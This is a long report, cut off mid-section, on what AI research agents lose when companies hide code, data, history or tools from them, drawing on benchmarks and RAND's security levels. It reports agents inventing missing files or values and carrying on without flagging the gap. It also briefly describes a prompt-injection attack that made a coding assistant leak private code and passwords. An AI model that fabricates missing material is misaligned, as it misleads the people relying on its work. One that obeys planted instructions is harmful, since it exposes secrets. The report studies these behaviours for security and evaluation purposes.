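# What AI research agents lose when their access to code, data and tools is restricted

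## What does restricting a research agent mean, and how is the cost measured?

A research agent is an AI model that carries out research or engineering tasks over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a terminal and search. AI companies now give such agents much of the work of building new models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. To do this work, agents read code, data and internal records that contain many of a company's most valuable secrets. To protect those secrets, a company can restrict each agent to seeing and doing only what its task requires. This presumably reduces the useful work agents do, but no published study has measured the loss directly by comparing research agents inside an AI company with and without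 such limits.

### One task: an unstable training run

Agents at Anthropic fix bugs, speed up training code and run experiments. They also help researchers work out why a training run keeps failing, a task that illustrates how much an agent may need to see.

Training a language model lowers its loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts text. When training goes well, the loss falls smoothly. *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, defines a loss spike as a sharp jump that interrupts an otherwise stable curve. Some spikes vanish within a few steps, but others ruin the run. Training of MIST, a chemistry model, produced spikes from which the loss never recovered by itself, and *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) warns that if such a spike goes unnoticed, the run keeps using compute but fails to converge.

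The loss curve alone doesn't show why the loss jumped. *K2-V2* often attributes jumps to aggressive learning-rate schedules and lag in the optimiser, the algorithm that turns errors into changes to the model's weights. *COPUS* (2026) describes one such lag. When the training system starts using more data per update, it also raises the learning rate, but the optimiser still scales its steps by an average of older, differently sized gradients. The steps are too large for a few updates, and the loss jumps.

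Bad data is the competing explanation for loss spikes. According to *COPUS*, the developers of Google's PaLM model saw roughly 20 spikes and dealt with them by going back about 100 steps and skipping the batch of data that had set off the spike. In the experiments in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), a few tokens (fragments of text) accounted for most of a spike's height. Skipping them removed the spike, but the model then learned less well overall.

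An agent that has to choose between these explanations needs to read quite a lot:

- The loss curve, the logs and other measurements from the run. Some obvious signals are weak: *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, finds that the gradient norm, a measure of how strongly the errors push on the weights, gives little warning of a spike.
- The run's settings and its repository, the store of the project's code with its history of changes. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a test built from 120 real failures in distributed systems, gives each agent an incident report, evidence such as logs or stack traces, and a snapshot of the repository from before the fix.
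- The training data around the spike.
- Saved copies of the weights. The MIST developers examined theirs and found that one statistic of the feedforward layers lost its spread immediately after the spike.
- The experiment history, meaning the record of what people and agents have tried, with settings, results and failures. The *K2-V2* developers compared their final run with the branches they had abandoned.
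- Chat threads and design documents, where somebody may have explained last week's change of a setting.

An agent's context is everything it can read while working on a task, whether it receives the material at the start or looks it up along the way. A model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at one time, is far smaller than a company's records, so even an agent with full access reads only a small part of them. Access matters because the agent can search the records.

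An agent's tool access is the set of actions the company permits it to take, such as running code, searching the web, querying a database or starting a training run. The MIST developers, for example, trained many variants to test their explanations for spikes. They saw none in models with fewer than ten layers, and stopped them by moving a normalisation step and lowering one optimiser setting. *MLToolBench* (2026) gives agents 67 diagnostic tools for inspecting data, checking code and diagnosing experiments. Its developers worked out what evidence agents had lacked in failed attempts and built tools to supply it. They then reran the tasks and kept the tools that resolved the failures. The collection is therefore a fair guide to what agents lack, but not to how much an average tool helps.

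The reports on training runs describe the work of human teams, but Anthropic provides one good example of an agent at work. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, changed one environment setting at a time, found an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash, reproduced the failure and confirmed a fix. This method depended on access to the cluster. The work took about two hours, compared with an estimated two to three days without Claude.

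### Four kinds of restriction

One kind of restriction hides part of the code. For example, the agent may see the training script but not the optimiser library, which another team maintains. This makes no difference when the fault is in the script. If the fault is in the library, the agent can still notice that the optimiser is not working correctly, but it cannot identify the faulty line and may settle on a wrong explanation that fits the files it has.

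A company can also hide data and experiment history. The agent then has the code that ran but cannot open the batch that preceded the spike. It also cannot learn that a colleague saw the same spike in March and spent a week ruling out the data as the cause, so it may repeat that work. The agent can recover some of the missing history by running experiments, but this takes compute, and a small test may not reproduce a fault that appears only in a large model.

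Removing tools limits what the agent can do but not what it can read. An agent that can read every log but cannot start a job can list plausible causes of the spike but cannot test them. A restriction of this kind is already in force at OpenAI. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes strengthened network isolation for higher-risk research workloads, so that a compromised workload cannot reach the internet or other internal networks without authorisation. OpenAI adopted such controls to guard against cyberattacks and misbehaving models, but controls meant to keep one team's secrets from another restrict the agent in the same way.

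When approvals are required, the agent keeps its tools but must ask a person or an automatic checker before it opens a file or restarts a run, then wait for an answer. If a person takes half an hour to answer and a diagnosis needs six approvals, the waiting adds three hours to a job like Anthropic's two-hour one. The agent may still solve as many tasks as before, so a benchmark that records only success can miss the delay.

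### Why a company would impose them

The case for restriction rests mainly on the kind of secrets being protected. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These insights are very valuable. According to the report, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

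Insights are also hard to secure. A trained model's weights are one very large file that a company can keep on guarded servers, but an insight may fit into a few lines of pseudocode, with copies in code, documents, chat and people's heads. A research agent with broad access searches these written sources and can combine the pieces in seconds.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe two ways this goes wrong. In the first, an employee without access to a repository questions an assistant that has access, and the answer contains secret information, perhaps without either side noticing. In the second, an attacker takes over the assistant. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack on GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, in which planted instructions made it leak source code and passwords from private repositories.

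A source who spoke to Fortune (2026) called the resulting dilemma a Catch-22, because an assistant that has taken in enough information to do its job has also taken in too much. The source was talking about models trained on confidential files, but an agent that only reads such files poses much the same problem while it has access.

Access is usually restricted by dividing information into compartments, each open only to listed people or agents. Under the need-to-know rule, they are listed only if their task requires the information. Compartments limit how much one compromised agent can leak, but they do less to reduce the chance of a leak. A leak from one compartment may still be very bad, because a single insight can be worth years of work.

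### RAND's five security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five cumulative insight security levels (ISLs), each matched to a stronger attacker than the last. A company can use the RAND framework to see what it would probably need against a given attacker, but it chooses the level itself.

| Level | Attacker | What separates the compartments |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Nothing: any employee who can log in can read any insight |
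| ISL2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Managers' judgement: teams share sensitive work only with those who need it |
| ISL3 | Ten experienced criminals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Documented compartments with codewords and access lists, which the company's login system enforces; monitoring of whatever crosses between them |
| ISL4 | A leading state's standard operation: 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys; an operating system that tags files derived from secrets and blocks unauthorised copying |
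| ISL5 | A top state's priority operation: 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Physically isolated sites with separate staff and suppliers; data crosses on removable media under a two-person rule |

The biggest change for an agent is from ISL2 to ISL3. Under ISL2's informal need-to-know, a researcher who decides that the agent diagnosing a spike should see the other team's library can share it. Under ISL3 the software blocks this, and the other team would have to prepare a mediated transfer, meaning a checked summary or answer in place of the original material. At ISL4, the limits on where such a summary may go also apply to any note the agent writes from it. ISL5 removes the digital path between top compartments, so an agent could not search across them even with permission.

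The levels are based on expert judgement, mostly about people. Twenty specialists contributed to a workshop in May 2025, when Anthropic's shift to agent-written code had barely begun, and only one of them listed AI research as an area of expertise. Many of the measures, such as confidentiality agreements, security clearances, travel limits and on-site living quarters, can apply only to human employees.

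Access lists, file tags and logs work for agents much as they do for people. The staffing rules fit agents less well, perhaps to the agents' advantage. ISL5 confines a researcher to one top compartment (or a tightly related set) because people remember what they have read. A company can start a fresh copy of an agent in each compartment and transfer no information between them. This works only if the company has not trained the underlying model on secrets from several compartments. Controls on using insights as training data already appear at ISL2.

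### Three measures of cost

The cleanest way to measure the effect of a restriction is an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures the change. A company would run the same agent on the same tasks with full access, and then again without, for example, the experiment history. The result depends a good deal on which outcomes the company counts.

Most benchmarks measure the share of tasks solved. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. OpenAI notes that many debugging tasks require searching through large quantities of information, so the score would probably fall early as material is withheld. However, the test does not vary access. Each bug also counts for 2.4 percentage points, so a modest loss would be hard to distinguish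 from chance. The score dates from September, and OpenAI has since surpassed that model. *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in November the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" on AI self-improvement, a level the September model had not reached.

A share also describes the whole set-up, not just the model. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, under the standard test conditions, and 99.9% with an adapter that kept its hidden reasoning between calls. The adapter also condensed long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard conditions withheld the model's own working state, so the gap doesn't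 show how much an agent would lose if company files were hidden from it. It does suggest how much a score can change while the model stays the same.

Time and money per solved task can change by a very different amount than the share of tasks solved. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model solved 72.6% of tasks in a simulated test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor solved 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Dividing time by share gives about 55 minutes per solved task for the new model and 114 for its predecessor. The share rose by about a tenth, while the time per solved task fell by about half. A restriction could leave the share almost unchanged but double the time per solved task.

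The quality of the final research result is the hardest of the three to measure and probably matters most. Skipping the troublesome tokens in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, for example, would pass a test that checked only whether the spike had gone, but would leave the company with a worse model. Anthropic reports a milder case from safety research on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Its agents closed 97% of the gap between a floor and a ceiling set in advance, whereas two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. However, the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

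### From a lower score to attempts per solved task

If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts, it needs on average 1/*p* attempts for each solved task. A fall in the success rate from 60% to 45% therefore raises the average from 1.67 attempts to 2.22, an increase of a third. If an attempt costs $30, the cost per solved task rises from $50 to about $67.

The effect of a fall in the share of attempts that succeed depends on the starting point as much as on the size of the fall. A 15-point drop from 90% to 75% requires 20% more attempts per solved task, while a drop from 30% to 15% requires twice as many. If the restricted agent also takes 20% longer per attempt, the two effects multiply, so a fall from 60% to 45% raises the time per solved task by 60%.

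When the success rate falls from 60% to 45%, failures grow faster than attempts, with failed attempts per success rising 83%, from 0.67 to 1.22. The extra failures hardly matter if an automatic test discards them, but if a person has to read them, that may be a larger burden than running the extra attempts. Anthropic already expects human review to become the bottleneck once people cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it.

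This calculation applies only if retrying helps. Suppose instead that the agent reliably solves 60 out of 100 tasks, but 15 of those depend on a file it can no longer open. Its success rate also falls to 45%, but retrying won't recover those 15 tasks, so someone has to grant access or do the work. The two situations produce the same score on a benchmark that allows one attempt per task, even though they need different remedies.

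### Why a benchmark loss is not a loss of research speed

Agent tasks are only part of a research project. If debugging takes up a fifth of a project's calendar time and now takes a third longer, the whole project takes about 7% longer. It may take no longer at all if the agent retries overnight while the team waits for computing time anyway. But when thousands of chips stand idle until someone explains a spike, each extra hour of diagnosis costs far more than running the agent.

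Benchmark tasks are also better organized than real ones. *DistDebug-Bench* uses incidents that an agent can diagnose from the material supplied. That is sensible for a fair test, but part of the job at an AI company is finding out which records matter, so tests of this kind probably understate the value of broad access. An ablation can overstate it, because a real agent that cannot open a file could ask a colleague.

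Output figures from inside a company are also hard to interpret. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated their own output at about four times what it would be without AI, and the company thinks that figure is somewhat high too. The total benefit of agents is so uncertain that a company could lose a tenth of it to compartments and not detect the loss in its own statistics.

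Most benchmarks also fix the goal in advance, while much of research is deciding what to try next. Anthropic asked its models to suggest a next step at 129 points where a researcher had gone down a wrong path. Its best model in April 2026 beat the human's choice 64% of the time, though the cases were picked because the human had room to improve. Choosing well depends on knowing what others have already tried. An agent that cannot see that another team abandoned an idea may repeat the same experiment, and if it runs the experiment correctly, a benchmark would count the task as solved.

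## How much do coding agents lose when part of the codebase is hidden?

Of the four kinds of restriction, hiding code has the most direct evidence, because researchers can delete files from a project and count how many tests an agent still passes. When a task needs the deleted code, the agent fails at the parts that depend on it, and extra searching doesn't help. It is much less clear how much of a codebase a typical task needs, which largely determines how much an agent would lose by being restricted to a compartment.

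### Why a small change depends on distant files

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to change a training script so that it measures warm-up in tokens instead of steps. Warm-up is the start of a run, when the learning rate rises to its full value. The edit itself takes a few lines in one file.

Other programs call the function that the agent has just changed, and one of them still passes it 2,000, meaning steps. The new code treats this as 2,000 tokens, which a large run processes in a fraction of one step, so the learning rate jumps to its full value almost at once and the run may become unstable. To prevent this, the agent has to find every caller and the configuration files that hold the old numbers. It also has to find the program that restarts a run from a saved checkpoint, because the checkpoint format stores warm-up progress in steps.

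A test probably checks the learning rate at step 1,000. That test will fail after a correct edit, and the agent has to read it to decide whether the test or the code is wrong. The team may also put the unit in the name of every setting, an unwritten convention that the agent can learn only by looking at other settings.

*RepoGraph* (Ouyang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from astropy, a Python library for astronomers. The bug report concerns one function, `separability_matrix`, which works on models whose class is defined in a different file. In the paper's tests, four older coding systems solved about a third more bugs on average when given a searchable map of where a repository defines and uses each function. Newer agents can find many of these links by searching, but only in files they have permission to search.

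In *SWE-Explore*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how far such links reach in 848 real issues from 203 open-source projects. To find the relevant code, they collected runs in which strong agents had solved each issue and looked for passages that separate runs had all read. The average fix changed 1.4 files but drew on code from 4.3. The relevant passages came to about 1,600 lines, in projects that averaged 180,000. In principle, a company could hide 99% of a repository from an agent with little effect on its performance, if somebody knew in advance which code it would need.

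Choosing that 1% is hard. One method is to follow import statements, in which a file names the other files it uses. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, tried this on tasks they had built, so they knew every dependency. Following imports found only 40% of the dependencies, and 60% of the links it suggested were irrelevant. The tasks deliberately included dependencies that don't appear in imports, so the method probably does better on ordinary code. It would still miss the configuration files and the naming habit in the warm-up example.

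### A simple model of missing facts

As an illustration rather than a measurement, suppose a task needs *k* separate facts, and the agent can see each one with probability *v*, independently of the others. The chance that it can see all of them is *v*^*k*.

With ten facts per task and 95% visibility, this gives a 0.95^10, or about 60%, chance that the agent sees every fact it needs. So if a company hid one fact in twenty, the agent would be missing at least one needed fact in about 40% of tasks. At 90% visibility, the chance of seeing everything drops to 35%. With twenty facts per task, it is 36% at 95% visibility and 12% at 90%.

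The independence assumption is weak because the facts a task needs tend to be in the same part of the codebase. Programmers divide code into modules partly so that most changes stay within one of them. If a company hides one of ten equal modules, and each task draws all its facts from a single module, visibility is still 90%, but the agent has all the facts it needs for 90% of tasks and none for the rest.

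If a task needs *k* facts and each is visible with probability *v*, the share of tasks with every fact visible is at most *v* and at least 1 − *k*(1 − *v*), or zero if that is negative. These limits hold whether or not facts tend to be hidden together. With ten facts and 95% visibility, the range is 50% to 95%. If facts are hidden independently, the share is 60%, close to the bottom of that range. Access boundaries that follow module lines should leave a higher share of tasks with every fact visible.

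Security boundaries may not follow module lines, though. A company restricts access to its most valuable insights, and one of these, such as a good optimiser trick, may sit in a library that every training script calls. Hiding that library removes the same information from a great many tasks, so it harms agents' performance about as much as hiding that amount of code can.

Mohammadi and colleagues provide a little evidence on clustering, from experiments that divided a task among several subagents. On a software update whose parts had to agree with one another, OpenAI's Codex succeeded in two of six runs with subagents and in all three runs with a single worker. On 12 unrelated fixes, Codex succeeded every time with or without subagents, and Claude finished about 30% faster with them. These results are only suggestive because there were so few runs. The experiments also divided the work rather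 than the permissions, so they are better evidence about poor coordination between compartments than about missing files.

### Removing required facts

The main experiments by Mohammadi and colleagues come closest to an ablation of code access. They used seven models and five agent set-ups (the software that gives a model its tools and files). A model can get a fact by reading it during the task or remembering it from training, so they tried cutting off each source.

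One experiment used four invented software libraries, each in a different programming language, so that models could not rely on memory. Models had to update code from version 1 to version 2, and each update had 12 requirements. In the 154 trials where models saw the request but none of the files, they met no requirements. When the prompt also included the change log and source files, models met at least nine requirements in 299 of 300 trials and all 12 in 213.

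When the hidden code is public and well known, models can partly make up for the missing files from memory. The same team tested an update to Pydantic, a popular Python library for checking data. In 32 of 36 trials without files, models passed the same 53 of 79 tests. The researchers then renamed the library's functions and settings, which kept its behaviour the same but made memorised names useless. After the renaming, models passed the same 24 tests in 66 of 70 trials.

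An AI company's internal code is more like the invented libraries than like Pydantic, unless the company has trained its models on that code. Experiments that hide parts of famous open-source projects probably understate the loss from hiding internal code. In a related test described in *RepoMirage and the Repository Context Reasoning Gap* (2026), Li and colleagues rearranged repositories without changing what the code did or removing information about how it behaved. Average success on the most demanding tasks fell from 66.8% to 25.3%. The agents may have relied on remembering the original layout, or they may be bad at following links between unfamiliar files.

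In their most direct experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues built tasks out of eight separate pieces of work. Each piece tied three files together through a random value, which the agent had to find in one file and write into the code. They withheld values by deleting the file that contained them or replacing its contents with filler of the same length. With zero, two, four, six and eight values missing, the median run passed 32, 24, 16, 8 and 0 tests respectively, failing only the four tests that depended on each missing value.

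The loss looks smaller than in the *v*^*k* model because the scoring gives credit for each test passed. An agent that lacks two of the eight values passes 75% of the tests but hasn't finished the task. If the company can use the code only when all eight pieces work, that run is worth nothing until somebody supplies the missing values.

The distance between the fact and the edit made no difference. Agents used a value just as reliably when 128,000 characters of other text separated it from the place where they needed it. Nearly all these runs succeeded, so the test could have missed a small effect, but it rules out a large one. For a company, this suggests that permission to read a file matters more than how close the file is to the agent's current work.

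Processing more text didn't help either, so retrying can't recover this kind of loss. With half of the values missing, every set-up scored between 50% and 53%, and with all of them missing, every set-up scored zero. The set-ups nevertheless differed widely in how much text they processed. With nothing withheld, Claude Haiku used 5.7 million tokens to reach the same perfect score that Claude Opus reached with 459,000.

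The experiment is harsher than a real compartment in two ways. No model can work out a random value, whereas a good engineer can often infer how a hidden function behaves from the code that calls it. An agent at a company might also be able to ask somebody. But the experiment is milder in another way, because the eight pieces of work did not depend on one another, so a missing value could do little damage elsewhere. In a training system, one wrong assumption about a data format can break every later step that relies on it.

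The information was hard to keep hidden. Mohammadi and colleagues discarded runs from four earlier versions of one of their sandboxes because each had left material such as answer keys or other trials' files readable. In the experiments with random values, they also had to hide the tests, which contained the values they had removed. A company that hides a library but leaves its tests and logs readable would probably reveal much of the library, so its agents would lose less.

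### What agents do without the missing code

Agents usually carry on when a file is missing. In the same experiments, some searched elsewhere in the repository, which is harmless, while others wrote a placeholder or made up a value. In one trial with all eight files missing, the agent created all eight itself and continued as if they were real. In a company, the hidden file does exist, so an agent that did this would be building a second version of another team's library. If anyone noticed the two versions, someone with access to both would have to reconcile them.

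Some agents do report that they are stuck. When every required fact was missing, Claude Opus reported the problem in all eight trials, Claude Fable in six of eight, Sonnet in two and Haiku in one. GPT-5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 never did. These samples are small, but a separate block of 96 trials gave almost the same rate for Haiku, so the tendency seems fairly stable within a model. It strongly affects how much a company loses by compartmentalizing its code, because an agent that reports a missing file creates an access request, while one that invents the contents may cause a bad training run.

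File-access records are a poor way to catch the problem. Mohammadi and colleagues found that agents tried to read the withheld files more often as more facts were removed. Their first score for how much relevant material agents had read counted files the agents had written themselves as evidence, so it was perfect in a condition where nothing was available.

Agents can also make mistakes by relying on what they remember of a library. In another experiment, the researchers renamed between five and nineteen items in a library and gave the agents the new names. Agents used the new names correctly 30% of the time when five had changed, and 18% of the time when ten or more had. They often mixed old and new names in the same file. AI companies build on public software and modify it, so an agent that can't see the private changes may well write code for the public version.

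Ordinary tests don't reliably reveal when an agent has guessed. *The tests passed the patch still guessed* describes a small trial in which the returns and warehouse parts of a program shared a function. The agent had to decide whether a requested change should apply to one or both, and in one version of the task it was supposed to ask first. Four runs changed the code without asking, and all four passed every test. The agents could see both parts of the program, but they lacked a decision about where the change should apply, which no test covered. An agent cut off from another team's design discussions is in the same position.

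Unwritten conventions cause similar trouble. Mohammadi and colleagues scored agents on whether they followed the better of two coding styles. Agents chose the better style every time when a written standard matched the existing code, 33% of the time when they had only the code to learn from, and never when the standard was out of date and required the worse style. An old summary of a hidden library could therefore be worse than no summary. However, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found that written guidance had no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs on real tasks.

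### Hiding everything except a few passages

Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment most like a need-to-know rule. On 150 issues, they hid the whole repository except for a few selected passages and asked the same coding agent to write the fix. They varied how the passages were chosen.

| How the visible passages were chosen | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| In hindsight, from runs that had solved the issue | 59.7% |
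| By CoSIL, a tool that searches along links between pieces of code | 59.3% |
| By five general coding agents | 41.3% to 50.3% |
| By two kinds of keyword search | 12.7% and 26.0% |
| At random | 4.7% |

A manager who decides in advance what an agent may read has less information to base that choice on than an agent that can look through the repository first. If the manager's list is about as good as a keyword search, the agent could fail more than half of the tasks it would have solved with well-chosen passages.

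The experiment has no full-access condition, so it doesn't measure how much agents lose in total when the repository is hidden. Zhang and colleagues kept only issues that strong agents with full access had solved at least twice. Because of this selection, those earlier results overstate how well the agents would score on a fresh attempt with nothing hidden.

In another test, the agent saw only some of the hindsight passages. On easier issues, its success rate stayed low when half were visible and jumped when three-quarters were. This fits the *v*^*k* model's assumption that an agent needs several facts together. It also suggests that agents read more than they need, since they solved many issues with a quarter of the passages missing. On harder issues, the amount of visible code made much less difference because the models struggled regardless. As models improve, they should be able to solve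 more tasks when they can see the relevant code, so they may lose more when it is hidden.

Agents can fail even when they see the right files. In CNCF's *Benchmarking AI agent retrieval strategies on Kubernetes bug fixes* (2026), an engineer tested agents on bugs from Kubernetes, a very large system for managing software across many machines. Agents that had found the relevant files often failed to connect changes across them or misjudged how far the problem extended. Some failures that seem to be caused by hidden code would therefore happen even if the agent could see all of it.

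*What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (Sam-Bodden, 2026) provides the best evidence that hiding code can do little harm. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 70 bugs whose fixes each touched at least two files. The model solved 19 bugs when given the complete contents of those files, and 25 when given only the parts that the known fix would change, plus some surrounding definitions. The gain could easily be noise, since six of the 70 results changed when Sam-Bodden repeated a condition exactly, but there is no sign that removing the rest of each file hurt performance.

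That result is less reassuring for a company than it first appears, because it supports only the fairly narrow claim that the rest of a file adds little once somebody has found exactly what needs changing in it. The shortened files showed the model where to make the edit, and finding that place is a large part of the job. Every condition also left out files that the fix did not touch, so the experiment did not test what happens when an agent can't see distant callers. And the model had to answer in one attempt, without running the code, which kept scores low in every condition.

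Sam-Bodden also tested whether a description can replace code. Claude answered 27 of 45 questions about how pieces of software behave when it could read the source, but only 4 when it read a short summary. Summaries from a leading model were no better than those from a very small one. The summaries were about a seventh as long as the source, so longer ones might have worked better. For the warm-up change, a description such as "schedules the learning rate" would leave out which unit the hidden library expects.

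Other published results are hard to use for this question. *Experimental Settings in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) examined ten studies of automatic bug fixing and could not determine for six of them whether the agent could read every file in the repository. *BeyondSWE* (2026) notes that most benchmarks of this type assume the main information needed is inside the target repository, which excludes dependencies on other teams' code. None of the experiments described here hides the history of changes while leaving the current files visible, so how much agents lose without that history remains unknown.

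### Reading everything or exploring step by step

An agent with full access still has to find the right files, so some of the loss blamed on restricted access might come from poor searching. *RECUBE* (Hong, Ascoli and Choi, 2026) provides a way to compare the two causes. It uses 366 Python files from 20 recent projects. It empties one file at a time, keeping the function names and any descriptions, and asks models to rebuild the file from the rest of the code.

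In one condition, the model received all the remaining material in its prompt. In another, it explored the same material with ordinary commands, as an agent does. The table gives the share of files for which the rebuilt version passed every test. In the last column, the agent also had tools that showed it which other files call the missing one, showed it similar files, and checked syntax.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Everything in the prompt | Exploring | Exploring with caller tools |
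|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small | 131,000 | 21.8% | 23.8% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 256,000 | 25.3% | 25.8% | 28.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 400,000 | 33.4% | 31.2% | 38.8% |

Exploring helped the model with the smallest context window by about two points and hurt the one with the largest by about two. Hong and colleagues conclude that exploration loses its advantage as windows grow. The results are consistent with that, but they come from three models that differ in much more than window size. Running one model with several window limits would test the conclusion properly. Window size clearly mattered on a larger version of the benchmark, with up to 338,000 tokens of material, where 39% of Devstral's tasks failed because the prompt didn't fit.

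These differences are small, which is the useful finding for compartments. The model is allowed to read the same things in both conditions, and whether it reads them all at once or bit by bit changes the result by a couple of points. In the experiments that took required information away, success fell to zero.

The caller tools made more difference, adding over seven points to GPT-5 Mini's score compared with plain exploration. The tools do other things too, so not all of that gain comes from seeing callers. But agents also scored nearly ten points lower on average on tests of how the rebuilt file worked with other files than on tests of its internal workings. In the second-hardest quarter of tasks, agents that looked at more of the callers tended to pass more tests, though there was no reliable relationship in the other quarters. An agent that can't see the callers of the code it writes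 might therefore do well on most tasks and badly on some difficult ones.

*RECUBE* hides one file and shows everything around it, which is nearly the reverse of a compartment, but it gives an idea of how well an agent can reconstruct a library that it isn't allowed to read. When models were given all of this context in the prompt, GPT-5 did best and got 37.6% of the files entirely right. GPT-5 is now well behind the leading models, which would presumably do better. This ability makes a restricted agent more useful, but it also weakens secrecy, because an agent that can rebuild a hidden file from its callers has learned much of what the company was trying to hide.

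### Newcomers and maintainers

People face a similar problem when they start work on an unfamiliar codebase. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, compared how long METR's own maintainers and outside contractors took on real issues from an internal repository. On the four issues timed for both groups, the maintainers took 5, 20, 5 and 5 minutes, while the contractors took 81, 113, 69 and 93. The contractors took about 6 to 19 times as long on individual issues and about ten times as long overall.

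The contractors' work was also somewhat worse. Two of their four solutions received full marks, one had minor flaws and one needed changes before the maintainers could accept it. The solution that needed changes was for the issue with the smallest gap in time, so the true difference on that issue was larger than it looks. The comparison covers only four issues, and one of the contractors worked on a slightly different version of the task.

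Being new to a codebase differs from having files hidden. The contractors were working on the repository itself, but they didn't know its tools or methods, and some had to find out what a particular program was for. An agent starting a fresh task is also a newcomer in some ways, even with full access. METR found that the contractors' times predicted the success of the models it tested better than the maintainers' times did. Those models, from 2024, were very familiar with the tools but had trouble with the wider codebase. On one issue, which required simple comments in ten files and took a maintainer five minutes, they had no complete successes in 30 attempts.

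The tenfold gap mostly reflects knowledge that the contractors could not pick up from the files in an hour or two, so a company shouldn't treat it as a measure of how much an agent would lose by working in a compartment. Current agents read far faster than people and can make up some of the gap by reading old discussions and design documents. They would lose much of this advantage if the compartment closed off those records.

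In the same comparison, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade a model's solution, while contractors took 8. The maintainers' scores also agreed more closely with one another, with correlations of 88% to 91%, compared with 50% to 60% for the contractors. If compartments leave fewer people who know the surrounding code and are allowed to check an agent's work, each check will probably take longer and catch less.

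## When does a narrower view cost nothing, or even help?

Agents lose a lot when a company hides code that a task needs, but much of what they read is unnecessary. Extra text costs money to process and can mislead, so hiding some of it might leave an agent just as useful or even improve its work. Several experiments seem to support this, but most of them removed material that the agent didn't need or could find elsewhere. A company protecting its secrets would choose what to hide very differently.

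### Instruction files

Many projects include an instruction file for coding agents, often called AGENTS.md, that describes how the code is organised, how to run the tests and which conventions to follow. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents with and without such files on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from less well-known ones.

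Files written by a model lowered the average success rate by 0.5 points on the popular projects and 2 points on the others, though both differences could easily be due to chance. They also raised costs by 20% and 23%, respectively. Files written by the projects' own developers raised success by 2.4 points, which could also be due to chance, and raised costs by up to 19%.

The agents followed the instructions. When the file mentioned the package manager uv, they used it an average of 1.6 times per task, and otherwise they almost never used it. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. However, the overviews of the code didn't help them reach the relevant files sooner.

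Gloaguen and colleagues then deleted the projects' other documentation and reran three of the agents. This time the model-written files raised success by an average of 2.7 points. The gain is small, but it suggests that the files hadn't helped before mainly because they repeated what agents could read elsewhere. Removing a duplicate does an agent little harm, but it also adds little protection, because an attacker who takes over the agent can read the same information in the remaining copy.

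*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* found a similar result in 288 runs. Claude Code passed the hidden tests in 53.3% of runs without an instruction file and 55.6% with the file in every prompt. For Codex, the figures were 58.8% and 56.9%. Letting agents look up pages of guidance on demand made no clear difference either. With only 17 tasks, the experiment had a 57% chance of detecting a true difference of 30 points, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

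The near misses help to explain the result. In one, the agent built a whole compiler optimisation but introduced a bug. In another, it refreshed a login token after a failure instead of in advance. These were mistakes of skill or design that the instruction files would not have prevented.

The guidance sometimes saved time. One project's guidance file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning and 2.44 times with it, and finished about 23% sooner with it. This comparison covered only five tasks, and the researcher looked for the explanation after seeing the results.

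In both studies, agents could read all of the code with or without an instruction file, so neither study shows that a company can hide code from agents without making them perform worse.

### Short runs and long prompts

In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026) report what looks like stronger evidence for giving models less to read. They first ran several models on 100 real bugs as agents that explored the code in small steps. The successful runs mostly stayed under 20,000 tokens. DeepSeek R1, for example, averaged about 8,500 tokens when it succeeded and 15,600 when it failed.

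Models then had one attempt to fix each bug from a single 64,000-token prompt that included all the files the fix would change. GPT-5 nano, which had solved 31% of the bugs as an agent, solved none. Another small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, solved 7%.

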